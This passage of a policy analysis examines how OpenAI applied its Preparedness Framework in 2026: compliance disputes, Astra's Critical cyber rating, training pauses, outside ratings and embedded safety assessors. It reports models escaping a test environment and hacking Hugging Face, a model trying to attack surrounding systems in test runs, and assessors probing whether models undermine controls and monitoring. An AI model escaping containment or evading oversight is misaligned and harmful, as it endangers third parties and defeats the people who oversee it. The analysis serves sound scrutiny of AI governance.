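OpenAI would have struggled to support that argument. In the system card, it admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes. It also wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that its monitoring of internal use wasn't adequate for a safeguards report. Yet OpenAI said in the introduction that the High rating was activating the associated safeguards, as The Midas Project pointed out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

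OpenAI therefore probably failed to follow its framework as written, though it may sincerely have meant something narrower. Whether it broke the law is for California to decide. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When Nolan returned to the dispute in July, she mentioned no official finding.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go further than the law requires.

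The new document is broader in some ways. OpenAI applies it to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below version 2's threshold for harm. It also covers "harmful manipulation", which closely resembles the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025, although OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory and hasn't defined any levels for it. For cybersecurity it uses three tiers, and the top two closely follow the definitions of High and Critical.

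The more important differences are in what OpenAI must do. The governance framework includes OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it omits version 2's instruction to halt development at Critical and the requirement for misalignment safeguards at High that caused the trouble in February.

OpenAI names this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under the California law. The Midas Project would probably have a weaker legal case if it made the same complaint about a model released today, because OpenAI's strictest promises are now mainly in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

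### Hugging Face and the first pause

OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a pair of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had only just released, and the other was a more capable model that was still unreleased.

Several safety experts thought that at least one of the models had met the definition of Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quotes Calvin as saying it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that a plain reading pointed to Critical but saw room for dispute because the definition mentions exploits "of all severity levels", which he suggested might require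 deeper access, such as control of an operating system's core.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and called a different model, Astra, the first it had designated Critical. That implies that the unreleased model was not designated Critical, but OpenAI didn't explain why in its posts about Astra.

The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence from February. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks a lot like long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI could perhaps reply that a test isn't "large-scale internal deployment". By September it had accepted the requirement for Astra, writing in the model's card that its framework required safeguards even for internal use, given Astra's hacking skills and ability to act autonomously.

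After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI described the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development because of safety concerns.

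### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident and that OpenAI was pausing internal work with the model if that work did not meet stricter security requirements.

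Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk. In February, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had weakened its own commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. OpenAI deserves some credit for slowing down when Anthropic's change had just made it easier not to.

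Eleven days later, OpenAI said a significant number of Astra projects and its largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. Forlini reported that the company had determined that Astra was Critical, but at that point OpenAI had said only that it "may" be.

OpenAI designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Version 2 of the framework gives two ways for a model to reach that level. OpenAI's summary of the finding relies on one of them, saying that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

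The best evidence came from experiments in which Astra attacked widely used, well-protected software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research. OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra took 29 hours to break through a web browser's defences using previously unknown flaws. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

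In a separate experiment, Astra took 12 hours to gain full control of an operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account. Johnston had thought the definition might require this deeper kind of access.

The benchmark results are less convincing. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model remembered some old flaws. On one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws.

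In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experiments covered only a browser and an operating system in any detail, which is weak evidence for a claim about "many" critical systems. The Critical rating seems reasonable and somewhat cautious, in keeping with OpenAI's approach to High.

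Astra was not Critical in any other category. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and rated it below High in AI self-improvement, although it fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve.

### The decision to release

In the same 1 September post, OpenAI said that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm and that it would release Astra soon. It released the model two days later, at first letting only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

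OpenAI based its case on two comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

These large improvements show that Astra is safer than its predecessor, but not that it is safe enough. Astra is also much better at hacking, so each failure could do more damage. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

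### What version 2 required

Version 2 told OpenAI what to do about a Critical model only in outline. The table compares its main provisions with what happened.

| Version 2 | Astra |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI paused work that didn't meet its new requirements and continued some smaller-scale work |
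| Have sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release | OpenAI had to devise the requirements, since version 2 has examples only for High |
| The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides | The leadership found the safeguards sufficient, informed by the group's recommendation |
| Publish test results and information about safeguards | OpenAI published a system card on the day of release |
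| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August and rated Astra Critical before finishing it |

The last row doesn't describe a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a commitment. It was still a serious omission, because OpenAI then had to work out in a few weeks what a Critical model needs, while a model it wanted to release was waiting.

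Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on when the instruction took effect. If it took effect with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI had little reason to halt, because it announced the same day that its safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI had applied the High rules to GPT-5.3-Codex when it merely couldn't rule out the capability. By that standard the instruction took effect on 7 August, and "halt further development" seems to require more than pausing the work that didn't meet new security rules.

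OpenAI could answer that it specified the new rules at once, which ended the halt for any work that complied. Version 2 allows this. It doesn't specify how strict a Critical standard must be, who outside the company should check it, or whether OpenAI has to publish it. On 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra. It was still holding back some smaller experiments when it announced the designation.

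The pauses were real and apparently expensive, and there is no clear evidence that OpenAI broke the rule. But the company itself set the conditions for restarting and judged that it had met them, and it released the model less than four weeks after first suspecting that the model was Critical.

### The Preparedness team and the next version

*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a mid-August Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. According to the report, senior staff in other teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

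OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin on 18 August. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists.

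Disbanding the team wouldn't have violated version 2, which assigns oversight to the Safety Advisory Group and doesn't require a separate Preparedness team. But it would have undone one of the four commitments OpenAI made in October 2023, which was to have a dedicated team test for these risks and maintain the policy.

The framework is due for replacement. On 18 August OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. The new version is supposed to combine safeguards for training and deployment, and OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described most of the existing document as dating from 2023. That is true of the basic design, but OpenAI made substantial changes in 2025.

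OpenAI gave no publication date for a new version and does not appear to have published one by 6 December 2026, which leaves version 2 in force almost 20 months after its release. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, though not necessarily to change it. It has also not yet published a standard for Critical models or the clarification of the misalignment requirement that it promised in February.

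## How outside raters scored the framework and OpenAI's conduct

### A score for a promise

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published the first rating on 31 October 2023, five days after OpenAI promised the RDP. For this rating, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had 15 researchers compare the companies' submissions to the Bletchley summit with 42 practices from the UK government's guide. A submission earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it didn't, so OpenAI missed out on points because it hadn't published the RDP.

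The researchers scored documents, so a company could gain points for clearly describing a practice even if it didn't follow it. The standard was also fairly lenient, because the UK government had collected practices that some companies already used, along with others still under discussion, and let companies judge which ones applied to them. MIRI complained the same day that the government hadn't asked for independent risk assessments. It thought some companies' policies were much better than others but that none was "close to adequate".

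### AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Seoul tracker

Later raters had an actual policy to assess. In 2024, Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on what he thinks they should do to prevent extreme risks. He considers their publicly visible conduct as well as their written policies, and sets the weights by his own judgement. He based his complaints that OpenAI had neglected fine-tuned tests and outside audits on the same kind of comparison, checking promises against published results.

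SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' risk management by how well they identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. In July 2025 it gave OpenAI 33%, just behind Anthropic's 35%, and rated no company better than "weak". The scores are low partly because SaferAI takes its standards from older dangerous industries, where companies are expected to state in numbers how much risk they will accept. OpenAI gives no number for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

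The Midas Project's tracker is narrower. It covers whether companies kept their promise, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. OpenAI had published its beta framework five months before it signed, so it started with an advantage over companies that had no policy.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the most regular rating, with grades from a panel of outside experts. Its president, Max Tegmark, had criticized version 2 as a race to the bottom. OpenAI received a D+ in the first edition, in December 2024, when Anthropic led with a C. By July 2025, OpenAI had risen to a C and second place among seven companies, with credit for publishing its whistleblowing policy and for testing models before adding safeguards.

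The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a C+. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, moved it back to a C. OpenAI now ranks second of nine companies, with 2.28 points to Anthropic's 2.66, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and an A+ 4.3.

| Domain, with number of indicators in 2026 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | B | C+ |
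| Current harms (9) | C- | C |
| Safety frameworks (4) | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety (4) | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability (4) | C+ | C |
| Information sharing (10) | B | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |

OpenAI's overall score fell by only 0.03 points, but that was enough to lower its grade from C+ to C. Its scores within domains changed more, some rising and others falling, although the panel also used two more indicators for current harms than in December.

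Existential safety, OpenAI's worst domain, assesses whether a company could control AI far more capable than people. Fortune (2025) quoted Tegmark as saying that reviewers found the results in this domain "kind of jarring" because many of the companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. OpenAI's D+ in 2026 still tied with Anthropic's for the highest grade in the domain.

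According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. OpenAI's grade for its safety framework didn't change, even though the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began between the two editions. The panel finished its work before Astra reached Critical, so the current grade doesn't reflect the framework's most important test so far.

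### Whether version 2 guarantees anything

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), a group of mostly Australian researchers, applied affordance theory to version 2 instead of giving it a score. The theory, which began in psychology, is about what an object lets people do. A football makes a game possible, for example, but only if people find it and want to play.

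They first compared the framework with a catalogue of AI risks that MIT researchers had sorted into 24 categories, and found that OpenAI prioritised tests in only three categories, and for only some of the risks within those. Then they went through the clauses about OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and assessed how strongly each clause pushed these people towards an action. A clause could request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow it. Only "demand" and "refuse" are strong enough that nobody can work around them.

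Take the sentence in which OpenAI says that its leadership can make decisions without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The sentence *allows* the chief executive to bypass risk evaluations, since he can act without the group that reviews them.
2. It *refuses* the SAG any power to block him.
3. The board's committee can review his decision, and the board can reverse it. But the framework only *requests* this oversight, because nothing in the document forces the board to act.
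4. The chief executive can therefore release a dangerous model if the board lets him, and the framework doesn't guarantee any safeguard.

The second step is hard to dispute. The only "refuse" in the study's tables of clauses restrains the safety group, not the people it advises. The first step goes too far, because a right to decide without the SAG doesn't include a right to skip the tests, which OpenAI requires elsewhere in the framework. The third step is weak because its evidence is out of date. Coggins and colleagues cite OpenAI's May 2024 announcement to argue that the committee isn't independent because Sam Altman co-leads it, but Altman left the committee that September, a year before the study appeared.

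A more basic problem is that the method barely separates good policies from bad ones. The study says twice that the framework can't demand anything because it is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file. That is equally true of any voluntary policy, including one that gave the SAG a veto. The study also claims that by dropping the Medium level from the framework, OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities. By the study's own definitions, "allows" would be more accurate.

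One reply is that a framework can guide a company without guaranteeing anything. OpenAI added safeguards when it began treating models as High, and it paused work on Astra when it suspected the model was Critical. It also tests for many risks outside the framework. The study lists deception, scheming, bias and hallucination among the risks OpenAI tested for in o3 and o4-mini.

This reply seems right about ordinary conduct. But a guarantee matters most when following the rule is burdensome or its meaning is disputed, and the study's conclusion is more convincing in those cases. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on its own narrower reading of the rules, and nobody outside the company could overrule it under the framework. California's law could in principle impose the missing "demand", but OpenAI's official framework under that law is now the Frontier Governance Framework rather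 than the Preparedness Framework.

### Why the raters disagree

In July 2025, SaferAI rated OpenAI's risk management weak, with a score of 33%, and the Future of Life Institute gave the company a C, but both ranked it second to Anthropic. Raters agree fairly well on which companies are ahead but disagree on the standard for passing.

The two ratings also measure different things. Only 4 of the 37 indicators in the 2026 index cover safety frameworks, while 10 cover information sharing. A company could therefore raise its grade by publishing more about its models without changing any threshold in its framework. SaferAI concentrates on risk management, where more disclosure helps only if it reveals good practice. Neither score measures whether OpenAI followed its own rules.

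The evidence on that question is thin. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the panel for the winter 2025 index worked from public material and a survey, which five of the eight companies answered. Survey answers can reveal new facts, but they are the companies' own accounts. In answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI said that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. It also said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant", which lets OpenAI decide what to report.

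Raters usually can't see what the SAG recommended, what evidence it had or whether the leadership took its advice. The public learned that GPT-4o's tests had been rushed because people inside OpenAI told reporters, and a rater who read only the scorecard would have missed this. A company may get a good grade because it follows its rules or only because nobody has seen it break them. A company that reports its failures openly can also score worse because it gives raters more to mark down, though the index offsets this by rewarding disclosure.

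### What the embedded assessors can see and publish

Better access might solve part of this problem. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Later that month, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before the assessors published their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

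On 16 November it announced the first four assessors, who would work inside the company, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, whether training encourages this and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
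- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

These assessors can see much more than any index panel. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), their access can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Transluce will also read models' raw reasoning and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

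Publication is more restricted. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot.

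Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for redactions and also bans publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that rule, Transluce couldn't have told the public about Astra in August, before its release. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report, which is an improvement because version 2 of the framework had stopped documents from going to the board automatically. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI and will report which of its access requests OpenAI refused.

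Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with anyone not on an approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed and thought the partners credible, but agreed that it didn't meet the pledge. Transluce also agreed, and wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

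For the Preparedness Framework, what the assessors study matters as much as their access. They focus on misalignment during training and internal use, where OpenAI's compliance was most in doubt in February. Apollo and METR may be able to determine whether the safeguards there work. But none of the four assessors is assigned to check OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity ratings, or whether its leadership followed the SAG's advice when it released a model.

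### The outside auditor

OpenAI has also agreed to hire an auditor. On 29 September 2026 it and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The companies choose their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews, as Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) explains. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced the following dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

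- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord.

The auditor would partly restore OpenAI's beta commitment to independent audits, which it weakened in version 2. Unlike the original, the new commitment has a date.

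The auditor will use a different standard, though. The accord's controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which fits the Hugging Face attack better than biological weapons. OpenAI will also write the minimum standards itself, and the list of commitments doesn't require the auditor to check compliance with the Preparedness Framework. The list also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, and it sets no date for finishing the work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.
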